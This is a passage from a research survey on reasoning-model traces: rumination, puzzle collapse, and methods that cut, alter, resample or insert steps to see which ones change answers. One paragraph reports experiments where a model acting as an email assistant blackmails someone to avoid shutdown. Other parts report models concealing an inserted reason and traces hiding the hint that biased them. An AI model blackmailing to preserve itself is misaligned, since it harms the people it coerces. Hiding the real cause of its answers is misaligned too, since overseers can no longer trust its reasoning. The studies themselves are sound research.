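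To decide which thoughts were promising, the team gave two smaller models each thought along with the correct answer, and accepted the thought if either model was fully confident that it led to that answer. By this test, more than 70% of responses with wrong answers contained at least one correct thought. But in a trial, the test also accepted about 18% of wrong thoughts. If these errors were independent, a response consisting of six wrong thoughts would have a 70% chance of appearing to contain a correct one. The finding is therefore weak evidence that reasoning models abandon good ideas.

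An intervention gives better evidence. During the first 600 tokens of each thought, the team lowered the scores of words that signal a switch of approach, such as "alternatively", making them about 20 times less likely relative to other words. QwQ's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 38.3% to 44.1%, so it had probably been leaving some good approaches too early. R1's switching words fell from 13.8 to 5.7 per response, but its accuracy rose only from 73.8% to 74.8%, so most of the missing words had apparently made little difference. Asking R1 in the prompt not to give up on its ideas lowered its accuracy slightly.

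R1 also tends to return to ideas it has already examined. For *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o label the stages of 400 traces and inspected the labels by hand. A typical trace restates the problem, works through to a first answer, and then reconsiders that answer in repeated cycles. Some cycles follow a new approach to the end. Shorter ones drop a new idea almost at once or go over an old one, which the team calls rumination. Asked how many bolts a robe needs if it takes 2 bolts of blue fiber and half that much white, R1 correctly got 3, then reconsidered the meaning of "half that much" several times.

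A harder problem is to count the ways 8 people can sit around a table if Pierre, Rosa and Thomas sit together and rotations count as the same. R1 treated the three as a block and got 5! × 3! = 720, the correct answer. It then fixed Pierre's seat, put the other two on either side of him, and got 240. The second count leaves out the 480 seatings in which Pierre is at one end of the trio. A solver that learned from the conflict between the two answers would look for the missing cases. In the published excerpts, R1 gets 240 again in cycle 13 and still hasn't settled which answer is correct, and in cycle 20 it gets 480 as a third candidate.

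The share of repeated five-word sequences in R1's traces rose with problem difficulty. Part of this increase may come from length, since longer texts repeat more phrases. Marjanović and colleagues found the same cycles in a 2025 version of Qwen3, but gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, wrote much shorter traces without them.

### Failed branches and wrong answers

Feng and colleagues compared 16 traces per question from each of ten models to separate the effect of a trace's shape from the difficulty of the problem. They used 300 competition mathematics problems and 198 science questions. For every model in both subjects, traces with a smaller share of failed steps were more often right. Shorter traces and those with less review also tended to do better, but less consistently. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was an exception in mathematics, where its traces with more review were more often right.

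The failed share can also help to choose an answer. Feng and colleagues sampled 64 attempts at each problem from the 2025 AIME and picked the one with the smallest failed share, which raised accuracy by roughly 5 to 13% over a random choice. They count this as evidence that failed branches cause errors, but a selection test can't show that. An attempt that happens to start with the right idea will have few failed branches because it went well.

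Editing the traces comes closer to testing whether failed branches cause wrong answers. Feng and colleagues took traces that had ended in wrong answers and cut each one off at the end of its first failed branch. They then had the model continue with the branch left in, removed, or replaced by a short summary.

| Model | Branch left in | Branch removed | Summary in its place |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 20.9% right | 29.4% right | 28.1% right |
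| gpt-oss-120b | 28.1% right | 36.4% right | 29.5% right |

If the models had learned from their failures, they should have done better with a note of what had failed than without one. R1 did no better with the note, and gpt-oss-120b did clearly worse. This is some of the best evidence against strategic search in these models, but it comes only from traces that went wrong, where failed branches are more likely to mislead. In successful traces, failed branches may help, like the count of 31 in the circle example.

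Some later work uses a program to choose which step the model returns to. Aichberger, Goliński and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Alternative Reasoning Traces for Hard Math Problems*, split a failed solution into steps, chose early ones where the model had been uncertain, and had the model write a deliberately different step and continue from there. They tested this mainly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is not a reasoning model. Going back to an uncertain step was useful, but deliberately changing strategy there added only a little. On MATH-500, the model solved 155 or 158 problems that its first attempt had missed, depending on the prompt, compared with 148 when the replacement step was simply sampled at random. Letting the model see the correct answer while it wrote the new step raised the number to 170.

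### Eleven attempts at one problem

Repeated attempts at the same problem can show whether a model varies its approach. In *Performance Analysis of Repeated LLM Attempts at a Research-Level Mathematics Problem*, Naskręcki examined eleven independent attempts at a FrontierMath Tier 4 problem he had written. His undated report, produced with help from Claude Code, describes the model only as a frontier language model with code execution, so readers can't tell which generation of models the findings apply to.

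Naskręcki divided the solution into seven steps and scored each attempt out of 7. All eleven attempts began by computing one key quantity, trying small cases by brute force, and relating two ways of counting the solutions. This took 20 to 30% of their tokens. They then followed five different strategies. Only one attempt fully worked out the last step, a symmetry that simplifies the final calculation, and only that attempt got the right answer. The result was still labeled "our best guess". Three others extrapolated from small cases and got answers that were 6.4 to 6.8% too high.

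The shared opening looks like a routine, though a sensible mathematician might also begin with small cases. Naskręcki's table doesn't support his conclusion that depth beats breadth, because the better attempts on this problem were both deeper and broader. The three attempts he describes as broad and shallow used only one or two strategies each and scored 0.5. The four he describes as deep used two or three and averaged about 3.6.

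### Puzzles that grow

A program can check every move in a puzzle, which is rarely possible in mathematics. Apple researchers used this in the best-known criticism of reasoning models. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, chose four puzzles whose size they could increase:

- Tower of Hanoi: move n disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2^n − 1 moves.
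- Checker Jumping: swap n red and n blue checkers along a line with one empty space, which takes at least (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- River Crossing: take n actors and their n agents across a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is there too.
- Blocks World: rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

The team compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, and R1 with DeepSeek-V3, the corresponding model without reasoning training. Each could write up to 64,000 tokens. On small puzzles, the models without reasoning did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, but every model's accuracy fell to zero on large ones. Giving the reasoning models the algorithm did not help. As puzzles neared the size at which their accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models began to write shorter traces,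 although they had plenty of tokens left. On easy puzzles, they often found the solution early and then went on exploring wrong ones. On harder puzzles they found it late, and past the collapse they tended to stick with an early mistake.

The main reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), came within days. Lawsen credits Claude Opus with most of the writing. He points out that River Crossing has no solution when the boat has three seats and there are six or more pairs, so Apple's program had marked models wrong for failing to solve unsolvable puzzles.

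Lawsen's point about output limits is weaker. At about 10 tokens per move, a list of moves for 12 disks fits in 64,000 tokens, but most models collapsed before 9 disks, as Lawsen acknowledges. He suggests that the models chose to stop, and cites one output that breaks off "to avoid making this too long". When he asked for a short program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, rather than a list of moves, several models nearly always succeeded, though he ran few trials. The program is a standard textbook exercise, so a model could write it from memory.

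Tower of Hanoi reveals little about search in any case, because anyone who knows the method has no choices left to make and only has to avoid slips. A solver that gets 99% of moves right would finish 8 disks about 8% of the time and 9 disks about 0.6% of the time. Slips could therefore explain a sudden collapse, but not why the traces became shorter. *LEAD* (2026) can distinguish wrong choices from slips. It gives models the best strategy in the prompt and asks for each move and the resulting position, so a program can check the two separately.

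River Crossing with up to five pairs is a fairer test of search, since the solver has to choose who crosses. Five pairs and a boat can be arranged in 2,048 ways, which a simple program could search instantly. But as *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) points out, a single unsafe arrangement makes the whole solution invalid, so the final score doesn't show whether the model made one mistake or chose its moves aimlessly.

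Puzzles that researchers know to be impossible can be informative. *Circular Reasoning* (2026), which studies loops in reasoning models, includes a Tower of Hanoi with 18 disks in which the number of moves for each disk must follow the Fibonacci sequence. Those numbers add up to 6,764, but 18 disks need at least 262,143 moves. The tested model, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen trained on R1's outputs, wrote the formula for this minimum, 2^n − 1, near the start of its trace. A solver that used the formula could have compared the two totals, found that the puzzle was impossible, and stopped there.

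Sébastien Bubeck's claim that the Apple effect is gone from GPT-5.5 onward is easy to test, because the puzzles can be scored from the final moves without the raw trace. He told Quanta Magazine that it would be interesting to revisit the results, but the article gives no new measurements. Kambhampati explains both the collapse and any later improvement differently. He thinks each model can follow steps only up to a limit set by its training, and that this limit is higher in newer models, though unevenly so. Rerunning the puzzles at the old sizes could not show which explanation is right. If newer models solved 10 disks but failed at 14, that would favor Kambhampati's, while steady success up to the output limit would favor Bubeck's.

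### The same shape without a search

A trace can have the form of a search without guiding one. For example, Kambhampati's group trained a small model on swapped maze traces. A graph of its traces would show extensive exploration of the wrong maze, yet the model still solved most familiar mazes. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test their assumption that a trace reflects the model's reasoning.

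A trace with few branches is just as ambiguous, because gpt-oss-120b might have chosen well at the start, or compared options inside its layers and written down only the one it picked. The graph is better at revealing faults. If a trace misses required cases or repeatedly tries the same sum, the written search is not systematic, whatever the model does internally.

The ten steps on the circle problem could come from a model that tried doubling, rejected it when it failed, and then found the chord argument. They could also come from a model that could already produce the formula and included a failed attempt because people's worked solutions often contain one. Either model would produce the same graph, with half its steps on failed branches.

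## Testing which steps change the answer

Experiments on the text of a trace can help distinguish these two explanations. If a model found the chord argument because doubling had failed, changing the failed check should change what it does next. If it could produce the formula all along, the change should make little difference. Researchers cut the trace short, change a step, restart the model from a chosen point, or insert a thought the model didn't write. These tests measure different kinds of influence, so a step that seems to have no effect in one test may seem decisive in another.

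### Cutting the trace short

The simplest experiment interrupts the model and makes it answer at once. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, did this after every sentence of a trace. They keep the question and the first i sentences, close the trace, and add the words "Therefore, the final answer is". The model completes the line, and the researchers record its confidence p_i, the probability of the most likely first token. The contribution of sentence i is then:

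gain = p_i − p_(i−1)

The sentence with the largest gain is the commitment boundary. The team also sets a threshold halfway between the model's confidence with no trace and its confidence with the full trace. An answer with confidence above the threshold is a final guess if it matches the answer after the full trace, and a mid-guess if it doesn't.

The trace and numbers below are invented. The model has to count the regions for 8 points on the circle. The correct answer is 1 + 28 + 70 = 99, but the doubling rule gives 128.

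| Sentences kept | Last sentence kept | Forced answer | Confidence | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (no trace) | 128 | 0.30 | no guess |
| 1 | With 1, 2, 3 and 4 points I count 1, 2, 4 and 8 regions. | 128 | 0.55 | no guess |
| 2 | It doubles, so 8 points give 128. | 128 | 0.90 | mid-guess |
| 3 | But I count 31 for six points, not 32. | 128 | 0.35 | no guess |
| 4 | Instead, count chords and crossings. | 99 | 0.30 | no guess |
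| 5 | There are 28 chords. | 99 | 0.35 | no guess |
| 6 | Each set of four points fixes one crossing, so there are 70. | 99 | 0.93 | final guess |
| 7 | The total is 1 + 28 + 70 = 99. | 99 | 0.98 | final guess |
| 8 | For six points this gives 1 + 15 + 15 = 31. | 99 | 0.98 | final guess |
| 9 | That matches my count. | 99 | 0.99 | final guess |

Reading the table from the bottom up shows where the answer stops changing. The forced answer stays at 99, with confidence above the threshold (here about 0.65), as far up as sentence 6. That sentence also has the largest gain, 0.58, so it is the boundary, and the three sentences after it do not change the answer. Reading from the top would be misleading, because after sentence 2 the model answers 128 with a confidence of 0.90. Nobody could know at that point that the answer would change, so the boundary can be identified only in hindsight.

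Scalena and colleagues tested three open models. When OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b worked on MATH-500, the largest gain in a trace was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so the answer usually arrived in a single step. The position of that step depended mostly on the model. Google's Gemma 4 often settled on an answer after 13 to 23% of its tokens, and gpt-oss-20b after 43 to 68%.

Many of gpt-oss-20b's traces went through mid-guesses before the final answer, and these traces were more than twice as long as the others. Separate attempts at the same problem tended to share mid-guesses. The mid-guesses are evidence that some changes of course are real, since the model would have given a different answer if the team had stopped it earlier. They don't show whether the model had a reason for the change, and strategic search requires one.

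The team then changed numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on the 2025 AIME by up to 5. The model kept its original answer in 61% of runs when they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary, compared with 95% when they changed 20% of those after it. When they changed 50% of the numbers, the figures were 27% and 72%.

These comparisons exaggerate the difference. When the team altered the end of the trace, the model could still use the sound first part. When they altered the first part, they removed the rest, so no later text could correct the errors. The heavier changes to the end of the trace also altered 28% of the answers, so the model does use that part.

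Scalena and colleagues call the steps after the boundary "epiphenomenal", meaning they have almost no effect on the answer. They warn that these steps may still help the model calibrate its confidence or handle follow-up questions. Stopping early can also reduce accuracy. The team trained a classifier to detect the boundary from the model's activations while the model was still generating the trace. On MATH-500, stopping at the first detection saved 39% of the tokens but kept only 89% of the full accuracy. Waiting for five detections in a row saved 26% of the tokens and kept 98% of the accuracy.

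Truncation has two weaknesses. The added words push the model to answer when it might have kept deliberating. The method also assigns little importance to a sentence that helps only later. In the invented trace, confidence falls at sentence 4, although the rest of the solution follows from that sentence.

### Changing a step

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (*Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, 2025) turned the test of altering a step into a "true-thinking score". They added a small random number, between −3 and 3, to each number in the step, or deleted the step if it contained no numbers. They then made the model answer immediately after the step and measured the probability of the answer that the full trace led to.

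They do this with the earlier steps intact, and again after altering the numbers in those steps too:

N = |P(answer, step intact) − P(answer, step altered)|, with the earlier steps intact

S = |P(answer, step intact) − P(answer, step altered)|, with the earlier steps altered

true-thinking score = (N + S) / 2

N tests whether the step is necessary when the model has all the earlier steps, and S tests whether it is sufficient to move the model toward the answer when those earlier steps are unreliable. Because of the absolute values, a step that misleads the model counts as much as one that helps it.

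An invented example shows why the score needs both N and S. Suppose a trace reaches 99 twice, first with a formula and then by counting. If someone alters the count, the model can still use the formula, and its confidence in 99 falls only from 0.99 to 0.97. N, which measures necessity, is therefore 0.02, and on that measure alone the count would seem to have almost no effect on the answer. If someone has already altered the formula, confidence is 0.60 with the count intact and 0.10 with it altered, so S is 0.50. The score is the average of N and S, 0.26.

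Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if its score is 0.005 or less. On MATH, nearly 30% of the steps by Nvidia's Nemotron3-Super-120B were decorative, as were about 35% of those by Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 60% of those by Qwen3.6-35B. These figures come from the version of the paper revised in 2026 and agree with the 30 to 60% range that Quanta Magazine gave. They depend on the threshold, the dataset and the small size of the alterations, so they are not a general measure of how much of a trace is fake.

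Larger models generally had fewer decorative steps, but Kimi-K2.6, which has about a trillion parameters, had more than Nemotron3-Super, which has 120 billion. For a 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs, steps on AIME problems scored about 0.03 on average and only 6.4% scored above 0.3, so a few steps accounted for most of the measured effect.

A low score can also mean that a step is redundant. In one published example, the trace finds the area of a quadrilateral, then calculates it another way by adding two triangles with areas 1.5 and 4.5. The total is 6, "the same result as before". Steps in the second calculation scored below the threshold. The calculation is correct and the model may have carried it out, but the trace already contained the answer. A model that can solve such a problem without a trace will also get low scores throughout, because the alterations don't change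 the question.

The score is also biased against early steps, because it is measured by making the model answer right after the step. If the model can't yet answer correctly at that point, altering the step can hardly lower its confidence. Sentence 5 in the invented trace, "There are 28 chords", would probably score low even though the final sum needs the 28. Zhao and colleagues found that later steps scored higher on average, which is consistent with this bias. They also found that most low-scoring steps were intermediate calculations, some of which may have been needed later.

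Other results suggest that low-scoring steps contribute less. Nemotron3-Super kept most of its accuracy on MATH after the lowest-scoring half of the steps was removed, but its accuracy fell quickly when high-scoring steps were removed. However, a pruned trace may still state the answer, so this test is less demanding than it looks.

A training experiment avoids that problem. The team fine-tuned a smaller Nemotron on 300 pruned traces, then had it solve new MATH problems from the beginning. Its accuracy stayed at 88%, while its average trace shrank from 732 tokens to 488. The paper calls this a 66% reduction, but the traces shrank by one third, to about 66% of their original length. Shorter traces were evidently enough for the model, at least on problems of this difficulty.

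Zhao and colleagues also computed the difference between the internal activations at high-scoring and low-scoring steps. They added this difference to the activations at altered steps that the 7-billion-parameter model had been ignoring. On AIME problems, adding it at the most effective layer made the model's correct answer wrong in 55.5% of cases, compared with 1.5% for a random change of the same size. The score therefore seems to reflect, at least in part, whether the model uses a step.

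### Restarting from a chosen step

A researcher can give credit to early decisions by letting the model finish its work. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, had a model write 100 continuations starting just after a sentence and 100 starting just before it. In the second set, the model usually writes a different sentence in its place. The team discards replacements that mean nearly the same thing and compares the final answers:

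importance = D_KL[ p(answers after a different sentence) ‖ p(answers after this sentence) ]

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. Suppose that in the circle example, 90% of continuations after sentence 4 give 99, compared with 45% after a different sentence in its place, and the rest all give 128. The importance of sentence 4 is then 0.45 ln(0.45/0.90) + 0.55 ln(0.55/0.10), or about 0.63. Sentence 6 might score close to 0, because nearly all continuations reach that step once the method is to count crossings. Resampling would therefore pick out sentence 4, which sets the method, while truncation would pick out sentence 6, where the answer appears.

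Bogdan and colleagues found this pattern in 20 traces from a 14-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs. Calculations looked most important when they forced the model to answer, but resampling gave the highest scores to sentences that set a plan or expressed doubt, including those that backtracked on earlier work.

One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first counted four bits for each of the five digits, for a total of 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and takes only three bits. Over several sentences, the share of continuations that reached 19 fell. At sentence 13, the model wrote that it would convert the number to decimal, and the share rose sharply. Forcing the model to answer at that point doesn't reveal the change, because it hasn't done the conversion yet.

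The model then calculated 419,430 and got 19 bits, noticed that this conflicted with its earlier figure of 20, and rechecked its arithmetic. It then explained that leading zeros don't count. This looks much more like strategic search than R1's repeated recounting of the seats around a table, because the model used the conflict to find the mistake. But this is one trace, and the study used only 10 MATH problems, chosen because the model solved them 25% to 75% of the time.

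Apple researchers applied resampling to harder mathematics. Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, define the potential of a partial trace c for a question x as the chance that the model will finish correctly from there:

potential(c) = P(final answer is correct | x, c)

The team estimated the potential at each point from 128 continuations, using traces on the 2024 AIME that ended in the right answer. They proved that the average potential across such traces has to rise, so the interesting evidence is in the shape of individual curves. Many had sharp rises, which the team calls insights when they come from a difficult step. Others had sharp drops, called tangents, when the model tried something that usually didn't lead to the right answer.

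In one trace, Qwen2.5-7B had to find the best dimensions of a box. Trying a standard inequality lowered the potential. Noticing that two sides played the same role and finding a root of a cubic equation both raised it. The last big rise came from simple arithmetic that the model often got wrong, so a step that raises the potential a lot may look trivial to a mathematician. The potential rises just as much if the model never proves that equal sides give the best value.

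A potential that stays near zero until the end usually indicates a guess. In one trace, Qwen3-0.6B wrote at length without making progress, then gave the correct answer, 80, while stating that its reasoning did not support it. Late rises of this kind appeared in 10% of that model's correct traces and in none of Qwen3-32B's. Excluding traces with late rises sharply reduced the scores of two small Qwen2.5 models when they had many attempts per problem. This is a reason to be cautious about using such scores to argue that a base model could already solve a problem.

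Bachmann and colleagues suggest that reasoning models go off on tangents more often than other models, but their figures don't show a clear difference. Tangents appeared in 41% of traces from Qwen3-0.6B and 18% from Qwen3-32B, both reasoning models, and in 40% from Llama-3.1-70B, which is not a reasoning model.

Their best evidence that the words in a trace matter comes from giving one model's trace to another. Qwen3-0.6B solved considerably more problems from the 2025 AIME when it started from the first 20% of a trace by Qwen3-32B. Traces from gpt-oss-20b, a model from a different family, also helped. The weaker model had no access to the stronger one's activations, so whatever helped it must have been in the text. This is hard to reconcile with the view that a trace is useful only to the model that wrote it. Some of the gain could still come from copying an answer, since certain models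 settle on one within the first quarter of a trace.

A step can be necessary even if the curve stays flat. Bachmann and colleagues give the example of a long multiplication that a model needs to do and always does correctly. Each time the model restarts, it does the multiplication again and gets the answer, so the potential doesn't change. Resampling finds the points where the outcome was uncertain, so it misses necessary calculations that the model does reliably.

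### Inserting a foreign thought

In the last kind of experiment, researchers put words in the trace that the model did not produce. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Almost every answer normally includes Einstein. They then began the trace with a thought telling the model to leave him out, either because it hated humans or for a plausible reason, such as the use of his name by pseudoscientific groups. The measure of influence is a simple difference:

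effect = share of lists with the expected name, without the insertion − the same share with it

The study covered 50 questions and 45,000 generations from three models. When Hao and colleagues asked the models afterwards why the name was missing, most answers did not mention the inserted reason.

| | R1 | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists with the expected name, no insertion | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.6% |
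| Lists with the name, hostile reason inserted | 26.4% | 8.1% | 7.8% |
| Lists with the name, plausible reason inserted | 43.6% | 7.1% | 13.9% |
| Follow-up answers that disclosed the hostile reason | 5.1% | 17.9% | 1.0% |
| Follow-up answers that disclosed the plausible reason | 35.3% | 70.9% | 14.2% |

The text of a trace can therefore control the answer. But these insertions were direct instructions, and a list has no correct answer that the model could work out for itself, so the results don't show how much a model relies on its own ordinary sentences when it solves an equation. Reading the trace, which in this case contained the actual cause, can still be more informative than asking the model for its reasons afterwards.

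Inserting text may also understate a step's effect. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied scenarios in which a model acting as an email assistant could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. When they inserted handwritten doubts, such as a sentence asking whether this was the right approach, the rate of blackmail hardly changed. They then restarted the model at the same points until it wrote a doubt itself. The model's own doubts had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail. The handwritten sentences often didn't fit the surrounding text, and the model ignored or quickly overrode them.

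A serious objection to altering steps is that a model would rarely write "28 chords" in one line and "31 chords" in the next. If the model ignores the altered number, it may have read the step closely and noticed the error. If it follows the altered number, it may be reacting to a contradiction it rarely encounters in practice. We can't tell from either result exactly how much the model relied on the original sentence.

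Macar and colleagues found that deletion can also mislead, because the model often writes the same idea again later. They kept restarting until an idea stayed out of the whole trace, and counted how many attempts this took. Sentences about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four rounds, and removing them barely changed the outcome. Planning sentences were harder to remove, and removing them changed the outcome more. In the circle example, a model that lost its sentence about crossings would probably write another one, so deleting it only once would make an essential idea look unnecessary.

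Another of their experiments used only natural text. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a professor's opinion that the answer was B, and selected traces that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then added these traces, one sentence at a time, to the same questions without the hint. The more sentences they added, the more often the model chose the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. A trace can therefore affect the answer and still be unfaithful, because it leaves out the hint that biased it.

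### Which steps readers think matter

Measuring the effect of a step takes dozens of continuations, while a reader can form an opinion in seconds. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested whether such opinions are any good. They define the importance of a step as its advantage:

advantage = P(original answer | trace including the step) − P(original answer | trace before the step)

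They estimated both probabilities from 50 continuations at each step. They called a step consequential if it very probably changed the chance of reaching the original answer by more than 10 percentage points. In traces by Qwen3-1.7B with its long-reasoning mode off, only 1.8% of steps were consequential.

Two steps from a geometry problem show how hard it is to recognize the steps that change the answer, since both read like ordinary second thoughts. In the first, the model wrote that it might have "made an error in the problem setup", and its chance of reaching the answer it finally gave didn't change. In a later one, it wrote that the error might be "in the coordinate assignment for point A". This led it to a wrong sign, and the chance rose from about 52% to 94%.

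Du and colleagues had language models with up to 32 billion parameters rate the importance of each step. The best model beat chance but scored only a ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allowed. The team then trained models to predict, at each step, the probability of reaching the original answer, and calculated the advantages from these predictions. This helped much more with wrong answers than with right ones.

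Suppose such a trained model reads 1,000 steps and picks the 5 it rates most important. About 3 of the 5 would be consequential in traces with wrong answers. Fewer than 1 would be in traces with right answers, although the number would be 3 or 4 using a second set of measurements. Du and colleagues suggest that obvious mistakes are easier to see than the steps that lead to success. Many of the decisive steps in wrong traces also just stated an answer, which made them easy to spot.

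A passage that looks like the moment of discovery in a successful trace may have made no difference to the answer, and the step that did may look routine. The mathematicians who read o3-mini's traces could judge whether an argument was valid and where it went wrong, but their impressions of what led the model to a right answer are less reliable. Excerpts chosen by eye because they look impressive are therefore poor evidence about how a model solves problems. It would be safer to find the influential steps by resampling and read those first, or to test whether a passage that seems important changes the answer.

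The readers in this experiment were language models, and expert mathematicians might do better. The traces came from small models, though the gap between right and wrong answers also appeared in longer reasoning traces.

### Easy and hard problems

How much a trace matters also depends on how hard the problem is for the model. Du and colleagues found that nearly every response to an AIME problem contained at least one consequential step, while responses to easier school problems often contained none. Their tests used Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, for which the AIME is difficult.

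The figures for decorative steps in the largest models come from MATH, which is now easy for such models. But ease can't fully explain the decorative steps, because larger models should then have had more of them, and they generally had fewer. Larger models may write less unnecessary text, but Zhao and colleagues did not test this. Earlier studies that altered traces had instead suggested that larger models' traces were less faithful.

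Scalena and colleagues concluded that the position of the commitment boundary depends more on the model than on problem difficulty. But they excluded every problem the model answered correctly without a trace, which removes the easiest cases.

Resampling can make a hard problem look easy because it measures only how often the model succeeds when it writes a new trace from a given step. With long reasoning turned on, the share of Qwen3-1.7B's responses that were likely to end correctly from the first step onward rose from 24% to 61%. Du and colleagues take this to mean that more problems are effectively solved before the response begins, but the model may still need to write out the work, as with the long multiplication. Forcing the model to answer at the start would test whether it does.

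| Test | Study | Hardest mathematics | Models used on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting short | Scalena and colleagues | 2025 AIME | three open models, 14 to 26 billion parameters |
| Changing a step | Zhao and colleagues | AIME, 2020 to 2024 | mainly small models; the 30 to 60% range is from MATH |
| Restarting | Bogdan and colleagues | 10 MATH problems | one model, 14 billion parameters |
| Restarting | Bachmann and colleagues | 2024 and 2025 AIME | open models, 0.6 to 72 billion parameters |
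| Restarting | Du and colleagues | AIME, 2024 to 2026 | Qwen3, 1.7 to 8 billion parameters |
| Inserting | Hao and colleagues | none | R1 and two Qwen3 models |

The hardest mathematics here is at the level of a high-school competition, though that was hard for most of the models tested. None of these results comes from research problems like those in FrontierMath, or from written proofs. The mathematics tests compare short final answers, which proofs don't have. To use these tests on proofs, researchers would have to grade every continuation for validity, so 100 restarts per sentence would take far more work.

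## Whether the checking in a trace does any work

Models often reach an answer in a trace and then write "let me verify". In a guess-and-check loop, the check determines which answers are kept, so it should matter more than most steps. But Zhao and colleagues found verification steps among the decorative ones, which have little effect on the final answer. Some of those checks may not have tested anything, but a sound check that finds no error also leaves the answer unchanged.

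### Kinds of check

Suppose a trace counts the regions for 7 points on the circle. It correctly finds 21 chords, but miscalculates the crossings as 34 instead of 35 and gets 56. It could then check the answer in several ways:

- **Restating confidence:** "The answer is 56. I am confident in this result."
- **Repeating the steps:** "Let me verify. 1 + 21 + 34 = 56. Yes."
- **Using another route:** "Let me verify. The first five entries in row 6 of Pascal's triangle are 1, 6, 15, 20 and 15, which add up to 57. That doesn't match."

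Restating the answer can't reveal an error. Repeating the sum would catch an addition error, but it reuses the wrong 34, so it misses that mistake. The Pascal check exposes the mistake because it doesn't use the 34, although it would miss an error that affects both methods, such as misreading the question.

A reader can tell these checks apart, but not whether the model would act on a failed one.

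### How often a check changes the answer

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how often models change an answer once they have one. They collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. A language model found every line that gave a candidate answer, and human annotators accepted about 94% of a sample of candidates. The team then compared each candidate with the next one in the same trace.

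After giving a first candidate answer, the model repeated its answer more than 90% of the time. Changes from a wrong answer to a right one mostly made up less than 2% of cases. Depending on the model, the text after the first candidate answer took up 17 to 48% of the tokens and raised average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

These figures make the checks look worse than they are, because most first answers were already right and no check could improve them. It is fairer to ask what share of wrong first answers the rest of the trace corrects, after subtracting any right answers that it spoils:

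net share corrected = (final accuracy − first accuracy) / (100% − first accuracy)

Applying this formula to the published accuracies for two of the models gives:

| Problems | R1 (May 2025): first → final | Net share corrected | Qwen3-8B: first → final | Net share corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 95.2% → 98.4% | 67% | 92.2% → 97.4% | 67% |
| Olympiad Bench | 78.4% → 82.6% | 19% | 72.7% → 80.3% | 28% |
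| 2024 AIME | 89.6% → 90.0% | 4% | 81.7% → 82.1% | 2% |
| 2025 AIME | 85.8% → 86.2% | 3% | 67.9% → 70.8% | 9% |

On MATH-500, the text after the first answer corrected about two-thirds of the wrong first answers, but on the AIME it corrected very few. R1 presented about six candidate answers per trace on MATH-500 and only three on the 2025 AIME, so it checked more on the benchmark where it had less to correct. But the MATH-500 result rests on only 24 wrong first answers by R1, and some of those may be mistakes by the model that extracted the candidates.

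Later checks still help somewhat. When Kang and colleagues used a detector to stop Qwen3-8B at its first candidate answer, the model used 30% fewer tokens, but its average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. The study also counts only what follows a complete answer as checking. If a model tests the doubling rule on six points before it answers for 40, that test counts as part of reaching the first answer.

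Kang and colleagues also tested what models learn from traces full of checks. They cut traces by Qwen3-8B after the first, second, and so on up to the sixth candidate answer, and fine-tuned two other models on equal amounts of each kind. Training on traces with six candidates instead of one raised accuracy by about 4 points, nearly all of it from better first answers. With R1's traces, later corrections accounted for more of the gain, 1.15 of 3.8 points. Training on more examples of successful correction did not make the models better at correcting themselves.

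Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. In one 7-billion-parameter model, it raised the accuracy of first answers by 7.7 points, but the gain from later reflection grew by only 0.1 points. Gandhi and colleagues had earlier seen reinforcement learning strengthen verification on Countdown, where answers are easy to check.

*Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that correct traces contained fewer backtracks than incorrect ones, even among traces of similar length, and that the backtracks in correct traces were usually longer. One thorough recheck may help more than several brief ones, but the pattern could also arise if correct traces tend to come from easier problems.

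### Models that doubt a correct solution

Cuesta-Ramirez, Beaussant and Mounsif (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models are not thinking straight*, tested whether models would accept a correct solution inserted into their reasoning. They split traces on 2024 AIME problems wherever the model had written "Wait" or "Alternatively". At each split, they inserted a full correct solution, worded as if the model had written it, and let the model continue. They tested three models. One, with 1.5 billion parameters, was trained with reinforcement learning, and the other two, with 7 and 70 billion, were trained on R1's outputs.

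The models often expressed doubt about the solution or discarded it. On one especially hard problem, none of them reached the correct answer with any confidence. In one trace, the model settled on the right answer, 315, only after nearly 3,000 more tokens, and with the qualification "given the time I have".

Cuesta-Ramirez and colleagues conclude that the models struggle to recognize valid solutions. But their short paper gives no overall rejection rate, and even a careful checker might doubt a correct solution that suddenly appears in the middle of other work. A better test would also insert equally fluent wrong solutions. If a model rejected those much more often than the right ones, its check would still be useful. As the earlier arithmetic showed, a guess-and-check loop can work even if it rejects some right candidates, as long as it doesn't accept many wrong ones.

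### Reading correctness from inside the model

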